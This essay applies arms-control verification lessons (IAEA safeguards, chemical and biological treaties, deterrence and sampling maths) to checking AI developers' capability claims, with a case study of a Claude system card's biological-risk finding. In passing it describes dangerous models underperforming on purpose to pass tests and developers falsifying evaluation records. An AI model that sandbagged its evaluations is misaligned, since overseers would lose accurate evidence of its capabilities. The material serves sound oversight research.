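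Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then tried it in a laboratory, with arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). No arms treaty has used it. As Mayhew and colleagues explain, past agreements counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads only indirectly.

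Even a flawless run proves only that the two objects match. If the host supplies two identical dummies and prepares the detectors for a dummy, every count comes out at 1,000 in every round. The inspector can't detect this from the counts, because they never learn what a genuine warhead's image looks like. Confidence that the reference is genuine has to come from its history. Inspectors might, for example, choose a warhead at random from a launch-ready missile, assuming that a state would be unlikely to put dummies on weapons it relies on, and then keep it under seal. The proof then depends on that assumption being correct and the seal remaining intact.

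### National totals for chemicals

A verifier can use a total only if both sides agree on what it includes. The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each but did not define which warheads counted. Each side declared the number it wanted to count, and the Congressional Research Service notes that neither could confirm the other's figure.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines its categories by listing chemicals in three schedules, according to the danger they pose and how widely industry uses them. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is an ingredient of mustard gas but is also used in inks and dyes. Every year, each member state reports its total production, imports and exports of the listed industrial chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The reports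 break down trade by partner country, but they don't show which company sold what to whom.

The OPCW can compare trade figures because two governments report on the same shipments. If one reports exporting 300 tonnes to a neighbour that reports importing 180, then 120 tonnes need an explanation. The OPCW can't tell from the totals which government is wrong, or whether anybody has cheated. A shipment may have left in December and arrived in January, an importer may not have realised that it had to report, or the two governments may treat a diluted mixture differently. Such mismatches are common and many have innocent causes, so a gap is weak evidence that somebody diverted chemicals to weapons. A country that did divert a modest amount could hope to hide it among the errors. Matching figures don't rule out diversion either, because both governments may have missed the same shipment.

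For chemicals that never cross a border, no second government reports, so the state that might be cheating supplies every figure on its own production. The convention therefore adds other checks, which Mayhew and colleagues describe. States also declare the relevant facilities, inspectors visit them routinely, and a member can request a challenge inspection at a site outside the regular schedule.

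### Iraq before 1991

During the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the inspectors visited. The full extent of the programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had not established whether they were complete. Mayhew and colleagues treat correctness and completeness as separate goals that can require different kinds of access. The IAEA had concentrated on declared material in declared facilities, so a state could pass every inspection by keeping its secret work out of its reports. A developer's score claim resembles a question of correctness. Its coverage claim, that nothing is missing from the report, is a question of completeness, so even a perfect check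 of the scores would not settle it.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, in Iraq and elsewhere, although every programme involved was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. Iraq had come close, which persuaded governments to strengthen the inspections. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it reports much more broadly on its nuclear industry, lets inspectors into places beyond its declared facilities, and grants them multiple-entry visas. Inspectors still have to know where to look, and Baker notes that they depend partly on tips from national intelligence agencies.

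Establishing completeness can take much more access than this. After South Africa voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons, the IAEA had to make sure that nothing remained. South Africa let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and they reconstructed the history of the whole programme. A state that has already given up its weapons has much less to lose from such openness than a state that still keeps some or an AI company with competitors.

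Baker's overall verdict on nuclear verification is favourable. He finds no known major failure in the strongest systems, which include safeguards with an Additional Protocol and the inspections under START I and New START. These systems caught every known attempt at a serious violation, but he counts at most a few such attempts, and his record can't include violations that nobody has discovered.

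### Biological declarations without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Since 1987 its members have exchanged annual declarations called *confidence-building measures*. The subjects now include high-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The treaty itself doesn't require these declarations, and no international body routinely checks whether they are true. In most years, fewer than half of the members submitted one.

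The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it, but secretly built an enormous biological-weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The declarations the Soviet Union began submitting in 1987 did not reveal the programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from defectors, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

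Members later spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats but would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. By this account, the inspections would have revealed too little to meet the minimum openness in Coe and Vaynman's model and too much to stay under the maximum.

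Part of the difficulty is that quantities mean little in biology. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial within days, using the same kind of equipment that makes vaccines. An inspector who weighed everything in the freezer would still not know how much the laboratory could produce by the end of the month.

### Where AI models differ

Limited data worked best for missiles, which can be counted and which need factories and launchers that are hard to hide from satellites. An AI model is more like the vial than the missile. Anyone with access to its weights can copy them without moving the original, so a database could list every declared copy accurately and still miss an important undeclared one. Unlike a missile's throw-weight, a model's score also depends on how skillfully an inspector questions it.

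A verifier of AI models has one advantage over a weapons inspector because it can compare two files exactly. If their cryptographic fingerprints match, the files are almost certainly identical, and the comparison has no counting noise. This would help with an identity claim, but it helps less with an absence claim, because the verifier would need a reference model that it already knows to be harmless. An older model that the developer judged safe can't be that reference, because a new model differs from it by design and somebody would still have to justify the original judgement.

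AI verification has no exact equivalent of the satellites used to monitor arms-control treaties. Outsiders can test a released model without relying on the company's reports, somewhat as Cold War analysts intercepted signals from missile tests, but they can't test a model that the company uses only internally. Computing power is a better prospect because reports from two parties could be compared, as the OPCW compares reports from importers and exporters. If a developer rents its computers, the cloud company could report the same usage separately, and the two totals should agree. A developer that owns its data centres would be the only source, like a government reporting its own chemical production.

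SALT II's rule on encryption failed partly because nobody had specified which missile-test readings the other side was entitled to see. Verifiers of AI developers' claims could repeat this mistake. California's SB 53 similarly lets developers choose what to disclose about their internal deployments.

Baker would rather verify something that can be counted. He considers rules on training large models, which inspectors would check through mechanisms built into specialised chips. He thinks the main difficulties could become comparable to those nuclear inspectors overcame, if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check the chips without exposing secrets. He also recommends starting with a limited system, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. One of his sample rules would stop a training run when the model's cyberattack ability reaches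 a set level on an objective benchmark. The chips might show that the run took place and stopped, but deciding when to stop it would still require a capability test.

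## How is the strength of assurance measured?

Baker's advice to start with a limited verification system is only useful if someone can tell how much assurance it gives. The inspections in Iraq showed that counting visits isn't enough. The IAEA can't measure every container in every nuclear plant, so it sets numerical goals for how large a violation inspectors should be able to catch, how quickly, and with what probability. It then works out how much checking those goals require.

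### Quantity, time and probability

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary of inspection terms defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. *Timeliness* depends on how long the state would need to turn that material into metal bomb parts. The deadlines in the last column come from the glossary's 2001 edition, and the agency may relax them for a state it has judged to have no undeclared nuclear activities.

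| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

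In the first row, the deadline is longer than the time a state would need, so a state that worked quickly could make the metal parts for a bomb, though not assemble it, before inspectors were due to detect anything.

*Detection probability* is the chance that a verification scheme detects a violation of a given size. The IAEA commonly plans for 20% ("low"), 50% ("medium") or 90% ("high"). To succeed, inspectors must select a container from which material is missing, and their instruments must then identify it as defective. If a violation lasts through five independent inspections, each with a 20% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But a state that needs only three weeks could finish before five inspections take place.

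A detection probability also means little without the false-alarm rate, because a verifier could catch every violation by accusing everyone. In nuclear plants that handle powders and liquids, the measured stock never exactly matches the records, even when nothing has been taken. If these errors have a standard deviation of 4 kg and a state removes 8 kg of plutonium, inspectors who set their alarm so that an honest plant would trigger it 5% of the time would catch the removal about 64% of the time. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they would catch it about 37% of the time.

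AI has no agreed equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards. The figure for plutonium is based on how much a bomb requires, but each AI developer sets its own danger threshold. A verifier can still calculate the chance of catching a false score, but two schemes with the same detection probability may cover very different dangers.

There is also no agreed deadline for findings, though a late one may be worth little. Daley argues that a system which detects a banned training run only after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". He wants the hardware to report during training and inspectors to have a rapid way to challenge what they see. California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are much slower.

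### What it takes to deter cheating

Governments care about timing because they want to be able to respond to a violation. According to the Arms Control Association, DeSutter, an official in the Bush administration, defined an agreement as "effectively verifiable" if the United States could detect a violation in time to have it reversed, or at least to reduce the threat and deny the violator the benefits.

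Verification can also prevent a violation if the other party expects to be caught. A party that weighs costs against benefits won't cheat if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the detection probability, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is the gain it would keep whether or not anyone caught it. Suppose a false safety report would let a developer release a model early and earn an extra $50 million. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $250 million. At 90%, about $56 million is enough. A weak inspection scheme can therefore deter cheating if the penalty is heavy and the developer believes that someone will impose it.

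The formula covers only deliberate cheating. A developer whose tests missed a dangerous ability may sincerely report that its model lacks that ability. No penalty for lying would change that report, though a penalty for careless testing might.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that have agreed to pause their most advanced AI development. One country is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it has been learning partly from the leader's progress, which has now stopped. If the leader discovers the secret programme in time, it resumes its own work and the race restarts.

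On Gan's scale of national benefit, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that nobody answers is worth 3.2. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*) on average. This equals 2.5 when *q* is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, so cheating is worth less on average than keeping the pause whenever the chance of detection is higher than that, even if detection is far from certain.

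But the discovery has to come before the other country catches up, and the time available shrinks as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding computers, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. Gan assumes that discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* per month, so the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). The table gives the rate needed to keep that chance at 32%.

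| Month of the pause | Months needed to catch up in secret | Discoveries per month needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

In the example, neither country gains enough from the pause to justify a monitoring rate above about 0.056. Monitoring is therefore no longer worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though the gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

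Gan states that the inputs behind the 18.9-month figure are illustrative, so it is not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence to estimate them. Halving that cost extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting. If each response takes two months to organise, the limit falls to 10.9 months. The payoffs above also assume fairly low chances of catastrophe, but the scenario that supplies several of Gan's other numbers puts the chance at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. At that risk, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because before month 6.1 the leader would rather stay paused than restart such a dangerous race.

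Gan also leaves out false findings and the exposure of secrets, which Coe and Vaynman treat as the main drawback of monitoring. Including them would probably make agreement harder. The more general result doesn't depend on the specific number of months. If a violator needs less time to gain a decisive advantage, verifiers have to raise the *inspection intensity* (how often, how deeply and how freely they may inspect) to keep the same deterrent effect.

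Deterring a violation is also different from stopping one. A country that cheats despite a 32% chance of detection succeeds 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 discoveries per month, six times the deterrent rate and more than three times the rate either country would pay for. The deterrent rate may be enough against a rival that calculates as the model assumes, but it offers little protection against a reckless one.

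### How many records to open

Detection probabilities are easiest to calculate when a verifier checks a random sample. Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 test records, ten of them falsified, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to each. The verifier picks 100 at random, and the developer must open them. Each false record has a 90% chance of not being picked, so the chance that all ten are missed is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The verifier finds at least one false record about 65% of the time, while 900 records remain private.

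The IAEA has a formula for the number of items to check:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of items, *D* is how many are defective, and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For a 95% chance of detection, *β* is 0.05, and the formula gives 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or 259 records. The number changes greatly with how widespread the falsification is:

| False records among 1,000 | Chance that opening 100 finds one | Records to open for a 95% chance |
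|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | 259 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 30 |

Sampling therefore suits a claim that could be false only if many records were false. In the running example, the developer reports that its model completed 24 of 200 tasks, and the danger threshold is 100. If the model had really reached the threshold, the developer would have had to falsify at least 76 records. A verifier who opened ten records at random would then find a false one about 99% of the time, and the other 190 transcripts could stay sealed.

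A single record can also matter, for example if it is the only transcript in which the model worked out a complete attack. The verifier then has to open nearly every record to be likely to find it, which leaves little privacy.

These percentages assume that the verifier recognises every false record it opens. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of catching at least one of the ten false records falls from 65% to about 40%. The percentages also assume that the developer sealed every record, because a sample can't include records that were left out of the pool.

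When a model fails every attempt at a test, a verifier can only put an upper limit on its true success rate. Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts to get help with a harmful task, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3%. For other numbers of attempts, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

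A success rate below 3% may still be too high. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts, yet an attacker who could try 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the limit to 0.1%. The limit also applies only to the kind of attempt the testers made. A hundred repetitions of nearly the same prompt are much weaker evidence than a hundred different approaches, and neither sets an upper limit on what someone with a better method could achieve.

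### How much a pass should reassure

A genuine test result can provide less assurance than people expect. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, 600 of 2,000 models (30%) are dangerous. Each model takes a test that dangerous models pass 40% of the time and safe ones 95% of the time. Developers report every pass accurately but misreport half of all failures as passes.

Of the 600 dangerous models, 240 pass and 360 fail, but developers report 180 of the failures as passes, so 420 dangerous models have a reported pass. Of the 1,400 safe models, 1,330 pass and 70 fail, and developers report 35 of those failures as passes, so 1,365 safe models have a reported pass. A model with a reported pass therefore has a 420/1,785 chance of being dangerous, or about 24%.

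Now suppose each developer has to prove its result, using a method with a negligible error rate. That eliminates false reports, so 240 dangerous models and 1,330 safe ones pass, and a model with a proven pass has a 15% chance of being dangerous. The last two rows of the table use a better test, which dangerous models pass only 10% of the time.

| What the reader knows | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger |
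|---|---|---|---|
| No test result | 600 | 1,400 | 30% |
| Reported pass, original test | 420 | 1,365 | 24% |
| Proven pass, original test | 240 | 1,330 | 15% |
| Reported pass, better test | 330 | 1,365 | 19% |
| Proven pass, better test | 60 | 1,330 | 4% |

If a developer reports that a model passed the original test, the chance that the model is dangerous is 24%. Adding proof of the result lowers this to 15%, improving the test lowers it to 19%, and doing both lowers it to 4%. Without proof, developers can hide half of the extra failures that the better test produces. Proof doesn't fix the original test's mistakes, so the 240 dangerous models that pass it still have genuine certificates.

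Bayes' theorem gives the same results using odds. The odds of danger before the test are 3 to 7. A proven pass multiplies them by about 0.42, which is the chance that a dangerous model passes (0.40) divided by the chance that a safe one does (0.95). If dangerous models passed as often as safe ones, perhaps because they underperformed on purpose, the multiplier would be 1 and the chance of danger would stay at 30%, however strong the proof of the pass was.

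Two people can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A proven pass on the original test lowers a 10% estimate that the model is dangerous to about 4%, and a 60% estimate to about 39%. A verifier can't settle such a disagreement by certifying the pass again. Publishing how often dangerous and safe models pass would be more useful, because each reader could then do the calculation. The rate for dangerous models is hard to estimate, though, because that requires a set of models already known to be dangerous.

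### Scoring whole systems

Few verification systems come with a detection probability for everything they are supposed to catch, so researchers also grade them by their features. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. The score combines six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms, with a weight of 2.0
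- how deep the inspectors' access goes, also 2.0
- whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or refuse them, 1.5
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover, 1.5
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties, with a lower weight
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means, also with a lower weight

START I scores highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran scores 48.82, and the Biological Weapons Convention only 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons average about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there are large exceptions. The Treaty on Open Skies, which lets members fly over one another's territory, scores 36.47, above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain such cases better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the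 Soviet Union could each demand thorough checks from the other, while agreements among many countries tend to have weaker checks.

The scores are less precise than they look. Wan and colleagues chose the weights because they think some features contribute more directly to verification, and their online tool reorders the treaties when a user changes the weights. START I's score of 58.69 doesn't mean that inspectors would catch 59% of violations, or that the treaty was three times as effective as the Biological Weapons Convention, which scores almost 19 although it has no inspectorate. A score for a treaty's provisions also wouldn't change if a party stopped carrying them out, as Russia did with New START in 2023.

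A combined score can also hide a serious gap, because points for one feature make up for the lack of another. Many checks at declared sites could raise the score even if inspectors had no way to look for undeclared sites.

For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting rules and checks triggered by particular events to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data. But they also conclude that verification works best when it prioritizes access and automatic triggers, so the kind of AI verification they consider most feasible would lack deep access, one of the two features they value most.

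Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four *AI Assurance Levels* for audits of AI companies. The levels differ in how much the auditor has to take from the company on trust, which depends partly on what access the auditor gets.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company as a whole.
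- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and covers more of its systems and procedures.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions.

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call for research and pilot projects on AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. In the running example, an AAL-1 auditor might confirm the 12% score but take the company's word about which other models it has.

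The levels show readers what they still have to take on trust, which a statement that "independent experts reviewed the model" does not. But the levels are only a ranking. They don't give the chance that an AAL-2 audit would catch a false report, or how much higher that chance would be at AAL-3. A thorough audit could also deserve a high level and still miss the danger because it used a poor capability test, as with the proven pass on the original test.

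Brundage and colleagues address timeliness separately. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger a fresh review, and software would continuously monitor the parts of the system that change fastest.

### How much is enough

None of these measures determines how much assurance a government or the public should demand. In a 1985 book on verification, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, separated the question of what the available techniques can detect from the political question of how much verification is enough, given that total certainty is impossible. 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018) calls verification "a political judgment in a technical guise" and distinguishes it from monitoring, which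 supplies the raw information.

Governments have sometimes knowingly accepted weak assurance. The US Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention even though officials had judged throughout the negotiations that it would be hard to verify, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). It is also a mistake to demand inspections for their own sake. A contributor to the journal describes "feel-good verification", in which inspections with almost no chance of finding a violation persuade people that the problem has been solved. A senator who knows that a treaty is hard to verify can allow for that, but someone reassured by such inspections may stop looking for other evidence.

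Daley draws on *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher's history of why disputes over verification arise and persist, to argue that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. His main example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken, and each visit would also give them an opportunity to spy. By early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

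Statistics could have informed the choice between three and seven inspections but not settled it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and recognise any test site they visit. Three inspections would then catch at least one test about 28% of the time, and seven about 55%. By the deterrence formula, a 28% chance of detection is enough to deter testing if the penalty is at least 3.6 times the gain from testing, and a 55% chance is enough if it is at least 1.8 times. A government that feared a secret Soviet lead more than losing the ban would want seven inspections, or many more, while one that considered unrestricted testing the greater danger might accept three. According to Daley, neither number came from a technical expert, and both expressed a judgement about how much uncertainty to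 accept.

A country could muffle the tremor from an underground test by setting off the explosion in a large enough cavity. How useful this would be depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction work and the other traces a tester might leave. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters emphasised how difficult the method would be and what would happen to a country that got caught. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such intrusive inspections.

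Daley expects the same dispute over any limit on AI training. Negotiators would have to decide how large a hidden training run the system must detect, with what probability and how quickly. An opponent could always propose a standard that no system can meet. He suggests that the parties test possible methods together before their positions harden. They would agree on the threats in advance and publish the range of uncertainty. Scientists from several countries did similar work on nuclear tests, and their methods later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system, but the work took two decades.

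## What can outsiders check in redacted and aggregated reports?

AI developers already publish reports on their models' dangerous capabilities and send others to regulators in confidence, though governments have not agreed on a standard of verification. How much an outsider can check depends on which version they receive and whether its figures are detailed enough to test the conclusion.

### Who sees which version

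A developer publishes a *system card* with a new model to describe the model's tests and their results. A *risk report* covers all of a company's models together and the safeguards around them. Anthropic wrote in an earlier edition that it expected to publish one every three to six months. It published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The report has sections on changes to the company's redaction rules and on which unreleased models it covers.

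Most leading developers have signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how to meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter give a *model report* to the European Commission's AI Office before they put a model on the market. The report describes the tests and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. The public gets at most a summary, and the company may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards from it.

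In the running example, hiding a dangerous score takes at least 76 false records out of 200, so a random sample of five would include a false one about 91% of the time. But the same sample would include the only transcript of a complete attack 2.5% of the time. The developer draws the sample, though, so the AI Office has to trust that the draw was random.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, this report describes the developer's risk assessments, whether third parties took part in them, and whether the model reached any risk threshold. The developer may redact what it considers trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025), as well as details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain, as far as it safely can, what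 kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the full text for five years, but does not have to send it to the state.

AI developers confidentially send summaries of the risk from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services, under the statute reproduced by CounselStack. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

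The office also receives reports of *critical safety incidents*, normally within 15 days of discovery. From 1 January 2027, it must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require this report to include capability results or anything from the confidential summaries. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. A model with a dangerous ability that nobody has misused might therefore never appear in the report.

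If the report counts eight incidents in one year and 16 in the next, readers won't be able to tell whether models became more dangerous or one company started to report more carefully. CalMatters points out that readers also won't learn which models are involved.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, with redactions where needed, and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither state routinely collects the transcripts that would let an official check a published test score.

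### The finding on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The model's *System Card* (2026) treats it as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning that it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The card finds that the model lacks "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and deploy a new agent.

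Anthropic supports the finding mainly by comparison. Across its tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. For the underlying reasons, readers have to consult Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which lists a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, misplaced confidence about technical matters, and mistakes that only an expert would be likely to catch. Anthropic holds its conclusion "with some uncertainty".

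Part of the evidence comes from experts who developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They rated that help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists gave it a 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. No expert gave it a 4. Reviewers also found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and doses that were guesses.

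Another exercise provides evidence against the finding. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Only two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from those teams, and the best team without a specialist outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design and Anthropic both conclude that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, though specialists still noticed technical problems that the model missed. This result is uncomfortably close to the definition of CB-2, although the task was defensive and nobody had to make the plan work in a laboratory. Because Anthropic published the result, readers can weigh it against the finding.

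People outside the company can check some parts of this evidence but not others:

| Question | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the published results fit the conclusion? | Any reader |
| Has the wording of the threshold changed? | Any reader who compares versions |
| Did a particular outside evaluator test for this danger? | Any reader, if the evaluator publishes its own account |
| Do the transcripts and rating forms support the published scores? | A regulator or reviewer who may open them |
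| Was the version in the expert exercises as capable as the final one? | A reviewer who may run both |
| Did anyone discard an unfavourable result? | Nobody outside, unless the company committed to complete records in advance |
| Could a real team make a new weapon with the model's help? | Nobody, including Anthropic |

Outsiders can find discrepancies by comparing passages within a card. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes all the evaluations as using the final version of the model. In its more detailed account, it says that people in the expert exercises generally used an earlier, helpful-only version, which it considers representative. Testers usually prefer such a version, but readers have to trust Anthropic that this one was representative. Outsiders also can't simply repeat the tests on the public version of Opus 5.5, because Anthropic has added safeguards that restrict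 biological requests.

Readers can also see how much small differences in a score matter. Anthropic updated the software for a test of virology questions with images. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 with the old software (0.59 to 0.56) but lower with the new software (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic doesn't consider such differences meaningful, and its figures support that view.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' policies, describes the older version as focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer version, which Anthropic called a clarification, requires a model to functionally replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it fell short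 of CB-2. Both judgments can hold under the newer wording because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing such a specialist.

Anthropic described that June decision as much less clear than the ones for earlier models. It then found modest gains in Mythos 5.1, and only modest differences between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Small gains can add up to a crossed threshold. If the threshold were 10% above Mythos 5 and each new model improved by 4%, the third successor would cross it while looking much like the second. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted this kind of comparison for another Anthropic model but complained that the company's autonomy tests no longer distinguish between models, so the company was "going on vibes". Anthropic's comparison for CB-2 is somewhat stronger than a comparison of total scores, because Anthropic also checks whether specific weaknesses have gone away.

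Outside testing adds less to this finding than readers might assume. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions external evaluators, including Frontier Design and the research organisation METR, alongside its description of the model's safety. METR (2026) explains that it examined only whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research. It had ten business days of access, used five tasks for its capability tests, and did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. None of this counts against METR's work, but that work is not evidence about biological weapons.

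A regulator with full access could settle several of the remaining questions by reading transcripts, interviewing the experts and running both versions of Mythos 5.1. It would still have to rely on indirect evidence about the event that defines CB-2, because testing for it directly would mean letting a team try to make a new weapon, which nobody should do.

### What an average hides

An accurate score can hide the result that matters. Suppose 12 of the 200 tasks in the running example are the successive steps of one harmful process. The model's 24 passes, reported as 12%, could include all 12 steps or none of them.

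The average also doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. A model that always completes the same 24 tasks scores 12%, and a model with a 12% chance of completing each task would score about the same. But in 20 independent attempts at a given task, the second model's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. The table applies this difference to the harmful process.

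| What lies behind the 12% score | Chance of completing all 12 steps, one attempt each | Chance with up to 20 attempts at each step |
|---|---|---|
| The model always completes the 12 harmful steps and 12 other tasks | 100% | 100% |
| The model has a 12% chance on every task | About 1 in 110 billion | About 38% |
| The model always completes 24 other tasks and never a harmful step | 0% | 0% |

The 38% estimate depends on the assumptions that the attacker can recognise a correct answer at each step and that failures are independent. Both are doubtful for some dangerous tasks. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. The model also tended to return to the same design however people prompted it, so 20 attempts may repeat the same mistake. Readers cannot tell from the developer's 12% figure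 whether these limits apply.

Averages of expert opinion can mislead too. The three chemists rated Mythos 5.1 at 3, 3 and 0, so their average is 2, a rating none of them gave. Anthropic avoided this problem by plotting each expert's rating separately.

It also broke down the results of a test in which models design DNA fragments for ten disease-causing viruses and try to get them past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one virus. But every model got the top score on the two criteria that cover whether a supplier could make the fragments and whether they would evade screening. The models had difficulty designing fragments that would assemble into something that works. A single percentage would have hidden that difference. Anthropic doubts that the automatic marking predicts success in a real laboratory, so even the detailed results should be treated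 with caution.

### How complete are the reports?

The best-known measurements cover openness in general rather than evidence about danger. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including how they made them and how people use them. The average was 37 for ten companies in 2023, 58 for 14 in 2024, and about 40 for 13 in 2025. The researchers changed their questions and the list of companies between the last two editions, so the fall in the average does not measure how much any one company reduced its disclosure. Companies earn points for disclosing information even if outsiders cannot confirm it.

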